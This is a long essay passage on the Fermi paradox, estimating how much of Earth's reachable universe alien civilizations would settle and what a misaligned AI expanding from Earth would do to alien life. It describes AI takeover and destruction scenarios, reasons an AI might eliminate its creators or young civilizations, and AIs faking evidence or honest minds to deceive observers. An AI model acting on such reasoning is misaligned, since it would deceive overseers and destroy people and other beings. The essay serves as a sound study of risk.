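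These surveys count much more heavily against civilizations that stop at one galaxy, or that expand slowly, than against fast intergalactic expansion. A typical galaxy in the sample that Huang and colleagues used is about 280 million light years away. An AI that set out from there at 90% of the speed of light would reach Earth about 30 million years after the light from its departure, so astronomers could detect it only during that period. A civilization that filled its own galaxy and stopped could stay visible for billions of years.

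An AI might also run its machines too cold for infrared surveys to detect. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), the machines should run fairly warm if building material is scarce, but much colder if the limit is the total energy available over cosmic time. The colder machines would glow at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and microwaves. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by Brian Lacki for galaxies completely enclosed by machines barely warmer than the background radiation of space. He found none among about three million galaxies, but his search could not detect partly enclosed galaxies.

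No waste-heat survey could detect a scattering of 10-kilogram probes. To test for those, people would have to search the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits around the Sun for artefacts.

### What each explanation means for Earth's share

Each explanation of the silence has different implications for V, the volume an expansion from Earth would claim, and for f, the share of that volume that alien civilizations would otherwise settle.

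| Explanation | Do others reach humanity's stage? | Do they expand? | Do they already hold the space near Earth? | Effect on V and f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life or intelligence is extremely rare | Almost never | Too few exist to matter | No | V is large and f is near zero |
| AIs die with their makers or stay home | Often | Almost never | No | f is near zero, and an AI from Earth probably never claims V |
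| Most of the filter is ahead, as Grace argues | Often | Rarely | No | An AI from Earth probably never claims V, but f could be high or low |
| Expansion is fast and hard to see | Sometimes | Yes | Not yet | Neighbours limit V, and f may be high |
| Expansion is quiet | Possibly often | Yes | Possibly | V may be near zero if the holders would stop an AI from Earth |

Grace's case depends on the total number of expansions, not on the share of civilizations that expand, so f could be high or low.

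If quiet expanders already hold the space, the effect of an AI leaving Earth depends on how they would respond. If they stopped it, the AI would gain almost nothing outside the solar system, and a takeover would change little for the galaxies beyond. If they could not or would not stop it, the AI would use starlight they had left alone, and might destroy their archives and the living planets they had been protecting.

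## How much of Earth's share others would take

If nothing from Earth ever expanded, other civilizations would settle some of the galaxies that Earth's civilization could have claimed, and the rest would stay empty. Estimates of the share others would settle, f, range from under 1% to about 90%, mainly because people disagree about whether to give more weight to universes that contain more copies of humanity.

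### How to calculate the share

The calculation needs two dates for every galaxy within reach: when probes from Earth would arrive, and when anyone else would arrive if Earth sent nothing. V consists of the galaxies where Earth's probes would be first, and f is the fraction of those that somebody else would eventually reach. Here are four galaxies with made-up dates, the first being the galaxy from the opening example:

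| Galaxy | Probes from Earth would arrive in | Others would arrive in | Part of V? | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion years | 4 billion years | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 billion years | Never | Yes | No |
| C | 6 billion years | 2 billion years | No | Does not apply |
| D | 8 billion years | 9 billion years | Yes | Yes |

V is three galaxies in this case, and f is two thirds. Galaxy C doesn't count because others would get there first.

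*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* does the same for simulated universes. Finnveden scattered about 100,000 points at random through a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years, so that each point stands for about four million galaxies. The simulation starts at the Big Bang and stops when the universe is about 60 billion years old and hardly any new planets are forming. In each time step Δt, the chance that an expanding civilization starts at a given point is

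1 − exp(−p · c(t) · w · Δt)

Here p is the share of Earth-like planets that ever produce such a civilization, c(t) is the number of planets, per year and per unit of volume, on which one could arise at time t, and w is the volume that the point represents. Each civilization spreads in all directions at 80% of the speed of light, and the simulation records the earliest date a civilization reaches each point. It leaves out any civilization that would already have reached Earth, since none has.

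These runs do not include Earth. Finnveden added it afterwards by comparing the recorded dates with the dates when probes leaving Earth now would arrive. Leaving Earth out of the runs does not distort this comparison if everyone travels at the same speed, even though an expansion from Earth would prevent some of the simulated civilizations from arising. A civilization that started behind Earth's frontier could never overtake it, so Earth's probes would still be first at every galaxy that civilization could reach.

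Some of the "others" who would recover V would therefore have evolved on planets inside it, before anyone else arrived.

### An estimate of 64%

At Finnveden's median for p, probes from Earth would be first to only 0.5% of the space they could reach, and others would eventually settle almost all of that. But p could easily be lower, and V grows quickly as p falls. Averaged over the whole range of p, Earth would get about 5% of the space within its reach. Others would eventually have settled 64% of this, while 36% would have stayed empty. (The summary at the top of the post rounds these to 70% and 30%. The figures here are from the full calculation.)

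Probes that sustain 80% of the speed of light can reach about half the volume that light can, or roughly 10 billion galaxies at Ord's density. An average V of 5% is then about 500 million galaxies. Without an expansion from Earth, other civilizations would take about 320 million of these, and the remaining 180 million would go unclaimed.

The 64% is an average in which universes count for more if Earth would get more space in them:

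average recovered share = Σ(W · V · f) / Σ(W · V)

The sums run over all possible universes, and W is each universe's probability multiplied by the relative number of copies of humanity in it. This is the appropriate average for the simple model, where losses are proportional to volume. A plain average of f would be higher, because f is highest in crowded universes, where Earth's share is smallest.

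The AI, or humanity's descendants, would already occupy the recovered part of V when latecomers arrived. If the latecomers could take the space by force, they would lose less to an expansion from Earth than the estimate implies, though a war might ruin what they were fighting over. Finnveden mentions Anders Sandberg's suggestion that defenders might be able to destroy everything of value before losing it, which would remove the incentive to attack.

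### How far the estimate moves

Finnveden was considerably more confident in the recovered share than in the exact value of p, because many errors cancel. If there are twice as many planets at every date as assumed, for example, p has to be half as large to fit the empty sky, and the number of civilizations stays the same. Finnveden thought the average recovered share was probably between 30% and 95%.

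Changes in timing do not cancel so neatly. Finnveden reran the simulation under several other assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of V that others would settle |
|---|---|
| Main case | 64% |
| Probes coast without regaining speed | 51% |
| Civilizations are visible from afar and expand at half the speed of light | 56% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to arise | 60% |
| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to arise | 73% |
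| They arise early, and planets also formed early | 49% |
| They arise late, and planets also formed late | 81% |

If civilizations could have arisen early, there have been many opportunities for one to reach Earth. The fact that none has is then stronger evidence that they are rare and that fewer are still to come. If most planets are only now becoming old enough for civilizations to arise, the lack of visitors so far is much weaker evidence about how many will appear later.

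Copy-weighting also favours the late scenarios, because in those scenarios a civilization that appears at the same time as humanity gets more of the universe. Finnveden calculated that the scenario in the last row deserves about 7.5 times as much weight as the main case, which deserves about six times as much as the early one. If all three were considered equally plausible before this weighting, the average recovered share would be about 78%. They probably shouldn't be, because the early and late scenarios are deliberate extremes.

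The possibility that conditions for life improved more abruptly is harder to assess. Gamma-ray bursts, which are violent explosions, may have kept sterilizing planets until fairly recently, in which case most civilizations might start at about the same time as humanity. Finnveden guessed that copy-weighting would favour such a theory by a factor of 10 to 100, but thought it unlikely that conditions had improved so suddenly everywhere, since the frequency of bursts varies a lot between types of galaxies. The other big uncertainty was whether travel between galaxies is possible.

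### Higher and lower estimates

Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a higher share. Cook found that if SIA is correct and nothing expands from Earth, other civilizations will take most of the volume. Cook plots the results as curves and doesn't state an average, but it can be estimated from the area under each curve. On the curve for a total utilitarian who weights copies, others would take about 84% of Earth's share, leaving about 16% empty. On the curve for SIA, they would take roughly 90%.

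The 84% is the figure comparable to Finnveden's 64%, because both give more weight to universes where Earth would get more space. The 90% weights universes only by their number of copies. Part of the gap between the two models is probably due to timing. The hard steps in Cook's model make late civilizations more common relative to early ones, and in Finnveden's own variations this raises the recovered share.

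In the grabby aliens model, f is practically one. In the blog post *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson expects grabby aliens to control the whole universe within a billion years. He contrasts this with the common view that all future value depends on what people do now.

Under SSA with the wider reference classes that Cook tested, f is probably close to zero. An average utilitarian who weights copies should act on much the same assumption.

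Without SIA or copy-weighting, the result depends on one's prior beliefs about the origins of life. Cook's priors imply a recovered share of at most about 50%, and Finnveden's, which make life far rarer, imply at most about 1%. These are upper limits because they are based on the chance that other civilizations exist and don't account for how much more Earth would get if they did not.

### Two possible universes

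A simple example shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the universe is empty and a 50% chance that it is crowded. In the empty universe, an expansion from Earth would claim everything in reach (V = 1), and no one else would ever take any of it (f = 0). In the crowded universe, Earth would get only a twentieth as much (V = 0.05), but others would take all of that share in Earth's absence (f = 1).

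Someone might conclude that others would recover half of whatever humanity failed to claim, since there is a 50% chance that they exist. But the expected volume at stake is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

and the expected volume that others would recover is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

Other civilizations would recover about 5% of the stake. A crowded universe is just as likely as an empty one, but very little is at stake in a crowded one.

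If the crowded universe contains 100 times as many copies of humanity as the empty one, and all the copies face the same choice with 0.05 at stake each, then together they have 5 at stake, compared with 1 in the empty universe. Others recover only the 5, which is five sixths of the total, or about 83%.

| Copies in the crowded universe for each copy in the empty one | Share of the stake that others recover |
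|---|---|
| 1, or no weighting by copies | 5% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

SIA with causal decision theory also gives 83%, so only someone who rejects both SIA and copy-weighting is left with 5%.

The real ratios can be far more extreme than 100. A universe where one planet in 10¹⁷ produces an expanding civilization could have 10⁸³ times as many copies of humanity as one where life arises on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰. With ratios like these, someone who initially gave a crowded universe a one-in-a-trillion chance would still treat it as far more important than the nearly lifeless one. This is why Finnveden's starting assumptions about biology had so little effect, and why anyone who finds the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning absurd should be suspicious of both 64% and 84%.

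One argument is that people who are unsure whether to weight copies should act as if copy-weighting were correct, even if they think it probably isn't, because it multiplies the stakes by an enormous number. This requires a common scale for adding up stakes under different decision theories, and it is doubtful that one exists. The same argument would also favor acting on any theory under which the stakes are large enough.

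The estimates might be too low even for people who do weight copies. Exact copies of humanity all see an empty sky, so few of them exist in the most crowded universes. Counting everyone who reasons similarly enough to make the same choices, including those who can already see aliens, would give more weight to crowded universes and raise the recovered share above 84%.

### Universes where civilizations barely meet

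The example leaves out the cases between empty and crowded, which may matter most. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had already used some of the same anthropic reasoning in *How hard is artificial intelligence?* to examine how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In a comment on Finnveden's post, Carl Shulman agreed with the density of civilizations to within a few orders of magnitude, but was less sure of the specific estimates. He added that for a total utilitarian, much or most of the expected value could still come from scenarios in which humanity hardly overlaps with aliens.

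Suppose the universe is completely full. If it had ten times as many civilizations, each would get about a tenth of the space. There would be ten times as many copies of humanity, each with a tenth as much at stake, so the total at stake would stay the same. This holds until civilizations are so sparse that they barely meet. Below that density, each already gets nearly everything it can reach, so having fewer copies of humanity reduces the total at stake.

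Adding a sparse universe to the example gives the following, with all three equally likely:

| Universe | Relative number of copies | V | f | Total stake | Part that others recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparse | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Crowded | 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Others now recover 7.5 out of 11, or 68%. The sparse universe counts for as much as the crowded one, and if it had seemed more likely initially, it would account for most of what is at stake, as Shulman suggested. These numbers are invented, but Cook describes a similar world that a total utilitarian should give a lot of weight. In that world, an expansion from Earth would get about half the volume it could claim without neighbours.

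V can also be large by ordinary standards even when the recovered share is high. Suppose aliens are common enough that Earth's expansion would meet them only 250 million light years away in every direction. At Ord's density, the sphere within that distance contains about 70,000 galaxies, with thousands of trillions of stars. Neighbours would eventually fill it if Earth did not, so events on Earth would determine who got those stars but would hardly affect whether anyone got them.

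### What burns away in the meantime

Most other civilizations would reach a galaxy later than probes from Earth would, and its stars would keep burning in the meantime. The simulations account for galaxies that move out of reach while a late civilization is getting started, but they count a galaxy as fully recovered no matter how old its stars are when a civilization arrives.

In the opening example, the alien settlers arrive three billion years after the AI would have. A star like the Sun emits about 30% of its lifetime's light in that time. Orange dwarfs, which are somewhat smaller and last 15 to 30 billion years, would lose 10–20%, and the longest-lived red dwarfs would lose almost nothing.

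If δ is the fraction of usable resources lost to delay, the recovered share falls from f to f · (1 − δ). Suppose there is a 30% chance that starlight is the main resource and the wait is long, and that δ is 20% in that case and near zero otherwise. The average loss is then 6%, which would lower a share of 84% to 79%. Applying the Reducing Suffering essay's factor of about two for late emergence in full would instead lower the 84% to 42%.

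That is probably too severe for crowded universes, where neighbours would be close and arrive fairly soon. Delay reduces what others recover mainly in sparse universes, where they would recover less anyway. In Cook's sparse world, the typical wait before a neighbour even becomes visible from Earth is about 20 billion years, by which time every Sun-like star shining today will have burned out.

How much an advanced civilization would lose by arriving late also depends heavily on what it could use. The universe contains about seven times as much loose hydrogen and helium as matter in stars, and stars form from this gas more and more slowly. A civilization that could use the gas directly would lose little, and one that could use dark matter might lose almost nothing.

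### Another intelligent species on Earth

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that the universe may not stay empty even if humanity dies out. Aliens might settle it. If a disaster killed every human but spared other animals, another species on Earth might also eventually build a civilization and expand. It would count among the others in f, since it would settle galaxies that humanity's successors had left unclaimed.

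After human extinction, there would be time for another intelligent species to evolve on Earth, and a delay of 500 million years would put only about a tenth of the galaxies now reachable out of its reach. If evolution generally tends toward higher intelligence, human extinction might do little more to the wider universe than cause that delay.

This possibility matters most to people who don't weight copies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new species would arise and expand after 500 million years. In the empty universe of the two-universe example, f rises from 0 to 0.18, because the new species would recover nine tenths of V if it appeared. The average recovered share then rises from 5% to 22% without copy-weighting, but only from 83% to 86% with it. In the crowded universe, a new species changes nothing because someone would take the space anyway.

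If human-level intelligence was itself a hard step, another species on Earth would be very unlikely to reach it after humanity was gone. But the results of the other candidate steps, from the origin of life to the appearance of animals, would all still be in place. If the last hard step was the appearance of animals, a successor might take only tens or hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

If the universe is empty, the reason therefore affects Earth's chance of producing another civilization. If intelligence hardly ever evolves, Earth probably wouldn't produce one. If instead life hardly ever begins, Earth is already past the hardest step and has a much better chance.

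How far evolution would be set back also depends on the kind of disaster. An engineered virus that infected only humans would leave apes, crows and octopuses unharmed. A war or a failed AI that wrecked the climate and killed most large animals could set evolution back by tens of millions of years. If only microbes survived, evolution would have to repeat steps that took billions of years the first time.

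## What happens to the life an expansion reaches

The recovered share is measured in galaxies, so it leaves out what an expansion would do to anyone already living in them. An AI from Earth might find planets where nobody has evolved yet, worlds with animals but no technology, civilizations that have never left their home planet, and rivals that are also expanding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), take a bleak view of how a misaligned AI would treat alien life. On the book's companion website, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities* includes a parable by Soares in which an AI burns all life on Earth for fuel and then rips apart other stars, including some that young alien civilizations orbit. It uses the galaxies for puppet shows that nobody watches. Outside the parable, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against giving absolute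 power to a mind that would kill its neighbours or prevent any from existing. Killing neighbours and preventing them from existing raise different moral questions, and an AI would probably prevent far more than it killed.

### Planets where nobody has evolved yet

An AI that used all the matter and starlight it could reach would prevent future civilizations without trying to, because no intelligent species can evolve on a planet after machines have taken it apart or enclosed its star. An AI that considered what might evolve on a young planet would also have a reason to intervene deliberately, since the planet could produce rivals and rivals are easiest to stop before they exist.

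If one-planet civilizations appear in a region at a steady rate and each lasts L years, and if no other expansion would have arrived for D years, then

number prevented / number found alive = D / L

With L at a million years and D at a billion, the AI prevents 1,000 civilizations for each one it finds alive.

The grabby aliens model gives a rough idea of the totals. If there are R quiet civilizations for every grabby one, and n hard steps, then about n·R·L/t of them are alive at any moment in a territory of average size, where t is the age of the universe. These are the results if n is 6, R is 10,000 and t is 15 billion years:

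| How long a civilization lasts | Alive when the AI arrives | Prevented over the next billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.0008 | 4,000 |
| 1 million years | 4 | 4,000 |
| 100 million years | 400 | 4,000 |

Nobody knows R, and all these numbers grow in proportion to it. If R were 10 million, the AI would find 4,000 civilizations that each last a million years, and prevent 4 million from arising.

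Most of the planets in the last column would already have life. With six hard steps, a successful planet passes one about every 0.8 billion years on average, so a planet that would have produced a civilization within a billion years probably has only one or two steps left and may well have animals. The AI would then kill the ancestors of that civilization, which would never evolve.

### Is a prevented civilization a loss?

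On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, a civilization that never arises is a loss if its members would have had good lives and a gain if they would have been miserable. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a March 2026 essay that discusses Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", points out that a total utilitarian's duty to fill the universe with worthwhile lives is impersonal, because failing to create someone does not wrong them.

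On the total view, the 4,000 prevented civilizations are also almost irrelevant. If each would have had 10 billion members and lasted a million years, they would total 4 × 10¹⁹ years of life. A single galaxy in which each of 100 billion stars supported 10 billion people for a billion years would have 10³⁰ years of life. On this view, nearly all of the loss comes from civilizations that would have expanded, and the simple model already includes those civilizations in f·a.

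On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A civilization that never arises has no members, so preventing it harms no one. The same goes for alien settlers who would have been born billions of years from now in V. Someone who holds such a view can therefore ignore most of f·a, although a neighbouring civilization would still have a complaint if it already existed and lost the chance to settle the space.

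Killing is different, even when the victims have not yet been born. If a species is living on a planet 500 million light years away when the AI's probes arrive, events on Earth cannot have affected who was born there until light from Earth arrived, shortly before the probes. The same individuals will therefore exist whether or not an AI leaves Earth, and they will be worse off if one does. Only a moral view limited to those alive today could exclude them.

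Many person-affecting views also include an asymmetry in which creating a miserable life is bad but failing to create a happy one is not. On those views, preventing civilizations from arising could only be good or neutral.

Someone who values diversity has a reason to count civilizations and not only their populations. Four thousand separate histories, each with its own languages, sciences and ways of life, might then matter a great deal even if one settled galaxy would have had far more people. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on this value when they describe a cosmic paradox of tolerance, in which people who want a universe full of strange and varied minds can't hand it to a mind that would make everything the same. But diversity may not be worth very much compared with other values. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, Owe and Baum (2024) found some case for valuing diversity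 in itself, but concluded that other values often conflict with it and outweigh it.

Fairness between civilizations gives another reason for restraint. Soares suspects that people would, on reflection, care a lot about aliens getting their fair share of the universe. But if humanity held three times as much space as a neighbour, he would not give away a third of humanity's stars to equalize the shares, because he expects most aliens to create less value with them. Fairness also may not apply to a civilization that does not exist. A neighbour with ships can claim a share, but a planet of microbes has nobody to claim one, and a planet of intelligent apes is somewhere in between.

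None of these views applies only to misaligned AI, because an aligned civilization that took every planet in the same volume would prevent just as many civilizations from arising.

### Living worlds without technology

The number of worlds with life but no technology depends on which step is the hardest. Suppose V contains 10¹⁷ Earth-like planets and Earth is the only one that ever produces an expansion. If the origin of life is the barrier, Earth may be the only living world. If life begins on one planet in a thousand and the barrier comes later, there are 100 trillion living worlds. Most of these would probably have only microbes if complex cells are also rare.

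The AI could build a swarm around a star without dismantling a living planet there, since a small dead planet like Mercury provides enough material in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. But the finished swarm would block the living planet's sunlight. To spare the planet, the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight and direct the swarm's waste heat elsewhere. Otherwise, the heat reaching the planet could roughly equal the sunlight it used to get.

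Letting sunlight reach an inhabited planet would take very little of the star's energy. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and collectors farther out could capture most of the light that passed through a gap in the swarm and missed the planet. The AI would give up more if it planned to remove the star's hydrogen and use it more efficiently, as the AI in Soares's parable does. To keep the planet lit, it would then have to leave the star alone or provide artificial light.

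Saving time would not be a good reason to destroy the planet either, since an AI that spent an extra decade mining elsewhere could still reach almost all of the same galaxies.

Some people would welcome the destruction of planets with wild animals, because it would end the animals' suffering. In a stable population, only about two of a pair's offspring survive to replace their parents. If a pair of fish produces a million eggs, nearly all the young that hatch soon starve, fall ill or get eaten. If most of them can suffer, and their short lives contain more pain than pleasure, a planet full of such animals might be worse than a dead one. On this view, destroying living planets raises m, the value of what the AI creates per unit of volume, but it lowers m for someone who thinks wild lives are good on balance.

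The argument depends on facts that biologists have not settled even for Earth. Newly hatched fish may feel little or nothing, and nobody knows whether animals on other planets would produce as many young as fish do. Destroying a planet would also end whatever was good there and prevent any civilization from arising that might have learned to reduce the suffering. A misaligned AI could also cause more suffering than it ended, for example by running detailed simulations of evolution to learn what kinds of rivals it might meet.

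### Civilizations on a single planet

A civilization that has never left its planet is about as helpless against the AI as the animals are, but it could become dangerous by building its own AI, perhaps within a few centuries. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) considers this problem for humans living under a misaligned AI. If the AI thinks they might build a second AI or side with a rival civilization, it may eliminate them before they become harder to control. The AI would have the same reason to eliminate an alien society with radio telescopes and computers.

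Malicious radio signals from a misaligned AI might arrive before its probes. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, which raised this possibility, proposes that people broadcast a warning while they still control the transmitters. The warning and the AI's signal would both travel at the speed of light, so a warning sent 10 years earlier would arrive 10 years earlier. That could give listeners enough time to decide not to run unknown code. Ten years would not be enough for a society like today's to prepare for the probes, but probes that travelled 500 million light years at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about five million years after the warning.

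### Reasons to spare weaker life

An AI with no concern for other species might still want to learn from them. A species that evolved separately would have a biology and a history that existed nowhere else, and *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that such data could be valuable in dealings with other civilizations. Leaving the species alive would also keep the AI's options open, since destroying it would be irreversible. But the AI could scan the planet, keep samples and records, and then use the planet's material for something else. Each year of observation would probably teach it less than the last, so curiosity alone would not protect a civilization for long.

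Even a small preference for kindness could lead an AI to spare inhabited systems. If one star in a million has a civilization or a promising young species, the AI would give up only a millionth of its resources by leaving all those systems alone. An AI that was 99.99% indifferent to others could still choose to make that sacrifice. But nothing guarantees even a small preference, and the AI might care about weaker beings in a distorted way, such as by wanting them to exist only in some form they would hate.

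Sparing a species also takes more resources if the AI leaves it room to expand. Sparing one planet takes few, but a civilization that would have settled a million galaxies loses nearly all of that if the AI leaves it one star. An AI willing to give up only a little would therefore avoid killing the species but still reduce f·a almost as much as if it had spared nothing.

A weaker civilization might be able to secure its survival through trade. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* disputes the idea that nobody trades with the powerless. Ants could clean buildup from pipes or wash the outsides of tall buildings, and people would plausibly find these services worth trading for. Trade creates value by matching one side's needs with what the other can do. One obvious obstacle to trading with ants is that people can't communicate with them, but an AI could probably learn to communicate with aliens.

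*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky, explains why the prospect of trade may not be enough to protect the weaker party. The theory of comparative advantage says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But it assumes that both parties continue to exist, and it does not imply that people on Earth can make more out of their sunlight than a superintelligence could. Owners have sent horses that could still do useful work to glue factories when the work was worth less than the hay.

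If an alien society uses its sunlight to make goods worth 3 units to an AI, the AI would rather trade with the society than ignore it. But if the AI could make goods worth 1,000 units from the same sunlight, it would rather take the sunlight. People mostly leave ants alone because they have no better use for most of the space and food that ants need. An AI that could use any matter and energy for its own goals would have a better use for everything an alien society needs.

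An AI might spare weaker civilizations because of how stronger ones could respond. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that an AI could spare its creators because it expects to meet powerful civilizations later. Those civilizations might see an AI that destroyed its creators as a threat and refuse to deal with it, or punish it. The same concern would give the AI some reason to spare young alien civilizations.

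The strength of an AI's reason to spare weaker civilizations depends on how it makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, the AI would spare them only if it thought this would cause others to treat it better. Under evidential decision theory, sparing them could be evidence of a good future, but ruthlessness could be too, if ruthless AIs tend to survive. The case for sparing them is strongest under functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who uses the same procedure. An AI that wanted others like it to show restraint would have to show restraint itself.

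The essay acknowledges that the signal may be hard to check. An AI could keep its creators looking happy for visitors, or kill them and fabricate evidence, and if everyone knew this, no one would bother to ask. A young alien species would be even easier to remove unnoticed, although a distant astronomer watching its planet might see the oxygen-rich air disappear. Powerful civilizations may also care no more about a primitive species than governments do about each other's farm animals.

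An AI might even spare a civilization in return for help from others it will never meet. *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden 2023) discusses this idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, many distant agents reason in similar ways, so an agent that helps their values gets evidence that they are helping its own. An AI that accepted this might give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. For this to happen, some of those distant agents would have to value the survival of young civilizations more than anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. The AI would also have to care about what happens far outside its own region.

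Finnveden estimates that this kind of cooperation could make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to work on how a misaligned AI would treat alien civilizations. He does not estimate how often an AI would be kind. However, keeping a small population alive might satisfy all the reasons for sparing weaker life. Its members could have no say in anything, and people concerned mainly with suffering might consider a long, joyless captivity worse than a quick end.

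### Expanding rivals

Only rivals could stop the AI. An expansion from Earth would probably meet them on most sides if either SIA or copy-weighting is right, but might never meet any if both are wrong.

The simple model assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. An early arrival has time to use planets and starlight to build defences, while an attacker has to bring everything across intergalactic space. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator could take over an empty galaxy but would face billions of defended stars in an occupied one.

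Defenders would also have some warning if they were watching and could recognize an attack's launch. If an attack set out from 100 million light years away at 99% of the speed of light, light from the launch would arrive about a million years before the weapons.

An attacker that only wanted to destroy would not need to slow its projectiles down. A one-kilogram projectile at 99% of the speed of light has about as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Enough of these could ruin a planet. They would do much less damage to a swarm of machines spread around millions of stars, so an expanding rival would be far safer from such an attack than a one-planet civilization.

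Arriving first would matter less if the latecomer had better technology. Even with equal technology, an attacker might gather the resources of a million galaxies and strike border galaxies one at a time. Reinforcements from 10 million light years away would take at least 10 million years to arrive. A weapon that copied itself could reduce the resources the attack required. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* repeats a suggestion that a single malicious civilization could send out one self-replicating probe that wiped out every technological civilization in a galaxy and prevented new ones from arising for as long as stars form.

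Earth's survival is weak evidence against such probes. If they had long been active in the Milky Way and attacked every planet with life, no humans would be here to observe the result. Probes that waited for signs of technology would have had only about a century to notice humanity.

Finnveden's simulations suggest how much fighting an expansion from Earth could add. The relevant galaxies are those that Earth would reach and that exactly one other civilization would reach even if Earth stayed home. If several others would reach a galaxy, they might fight over it without Earth, and if none would, Earth would have no one to fight there. The galaxies contested only because Earth expanded make up about 1.7% of the space its probes can reach, or roughly 170 million galaxies, which is a little over a third as much space as Earth would reach first.

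This figure is the same for an aligned civilization and a misaligned AI if they travel equally fast. It measures the opportunity for conflict, which the two might use very differently.

### War or trade at the border

Soares does not expect much violence between mature civilizations. He thinks each will have discovered nearly all the technology that physics allows by the time they meet, so neither will have an advantage in knowledge. He also doubts that one could destroy another that covers many galaxies without using a lot of resources. Both sides would then do better by negotiating than by fighting, whatever their goals.

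Suppose two civilizations want the same 100 galaxies. A war would ruin 20 of them, and the first civilization would have a 60% chance of winning the other 80. Fighting would therefore get the first civilization 48 galaxies on average and the second 32. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the first between 48 and 68 galaxies. If they agree about the odds, they can choose such a division and avoid the war.

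Aliens might fight wars that leave both sides worse off, as people often do. Soares replies that ways of reaching profitable agreements are a kind of technology, which ambitious civilizations will probably develop for the same reason they develop other useful things. His argument does not assume that aliens are kind, and he guesses that many would be grudging trading partners who would kill humans if humans were weaker. The argument is therefore a reason to expect peace between rivals, but it gives almost no reason to expect that anyone who cannot fight back would be spared.

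The two sides might still disagree about the odds or doubt each other's promises. In supplementary material to their book, quoted in *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. The essay answers that letting a stranger inspect its mind would expose an AI's weaknesses, and that a more advanced AI might fake an honest mind. This is a serious problem when the sides do not know which is more capable, but less so if Soares is right that technology has a ceiling and both have reached it.

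Distance makes agreements between civilizations harder. *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that civilizations might be able to verify only what happens at the border, and that long delays could turn a relationship into something like a single exchange. Two civilizations 100 million light years apart would need 200 million years to ask a question and hear the answer. But neighbours whose frontiers touch can talk quickly at the border, and each could authorize its representatives there to make a deal.

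The case for attacking first rests on the same delays. A civilization that detects another cannot know whether it is friendly, and cannot wait for an answer, because the other may become dangerous before a reply arrives. Each side also knows the other is thinking this way. According to the dark forest hypothesis, civilizations therefore stay hidden and destroy any others they find. The economist Naudé draws on this hypothesis in a paper on existential risk and concludes that humanity should speed up AI development as a precaution.

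That logic depends on a first strike leaving nobody able to retaliate. It is most convincing against a civilization on one planet and least convincing against one spread across many galaxies, where survivors would know they had an enemy. An expanding civilization also could not hide for long, unless it left the stars it reached looking untouched. Speeding up AI is a strange precaution too if it might produce a misaligned AI at home, which is a much nearer danger than an alien one.

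Defenders might also deter attacks with the scorched-earth strategy Sandberg suggested, for example by threatening to throw a galaxy's useful matter into black holes or burn through its fuel before they lose control of it. Destroying the galaxy would not help a side that had already lost, so defenders would need to make the threat believable, perhaps by installing machines that carry it out automatically.

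This would deter only attackers who wanted the resources, not those who feared a future rival or wanted to end suffering in the defender's territory. A false alarm might also destroy a galaxy that nobody had attacked. And if an alien civilization attacked anyway, the AI's scorched-earth policy would leave even less for others than the AI had already left them.

### The cosmic host

A new AI might also respect the wishes of powerful beings it never meets. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever entities have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale, across everything that exists. The host might include galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or beings running our world as a simulation. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several separate ways one could. For example, space may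 be infinite, or there may be many other universes.

The host's members might share norms even if some of them could never communicate. Advanced civilizations might develop similar values as they mature, or each might predict what the others would do and adjust its behaviour to match. Bostrom gives both moral and prudential reasons to respect such norms. If everyone else in a train compartment wants the window open, he argues, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. The prudential reason is that the host may be able to affect things you care about.

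Bostrom expects superintelligences to understand the reasons for following cosmic norms, and to follow those norms when it is prudent. They would act on the moral reasons only if they had moral motives. A misaligned AI without such motives would leave a weak civilization alone only if it expected to gain something from the cosmic host or avoid a penalty.

Bostrom thinks the host might care even more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what its goals are. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies, so they should be fairly easy to satisfy. An AI that always wanted more would be a worse neighbour. If alignment failures produce such AIs with various competing goals, the host might prefer that humanity solve alignment. But if nearly all failures led to the same goal, and most of the host consisted of AIs with that goal, the host might welcome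 another one.

The norms might not protect weak civilizations. Bostrom mentions several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per civilization and more votes for the powerful. If the powerful got more votes, a species on one planet would have almost no influence.

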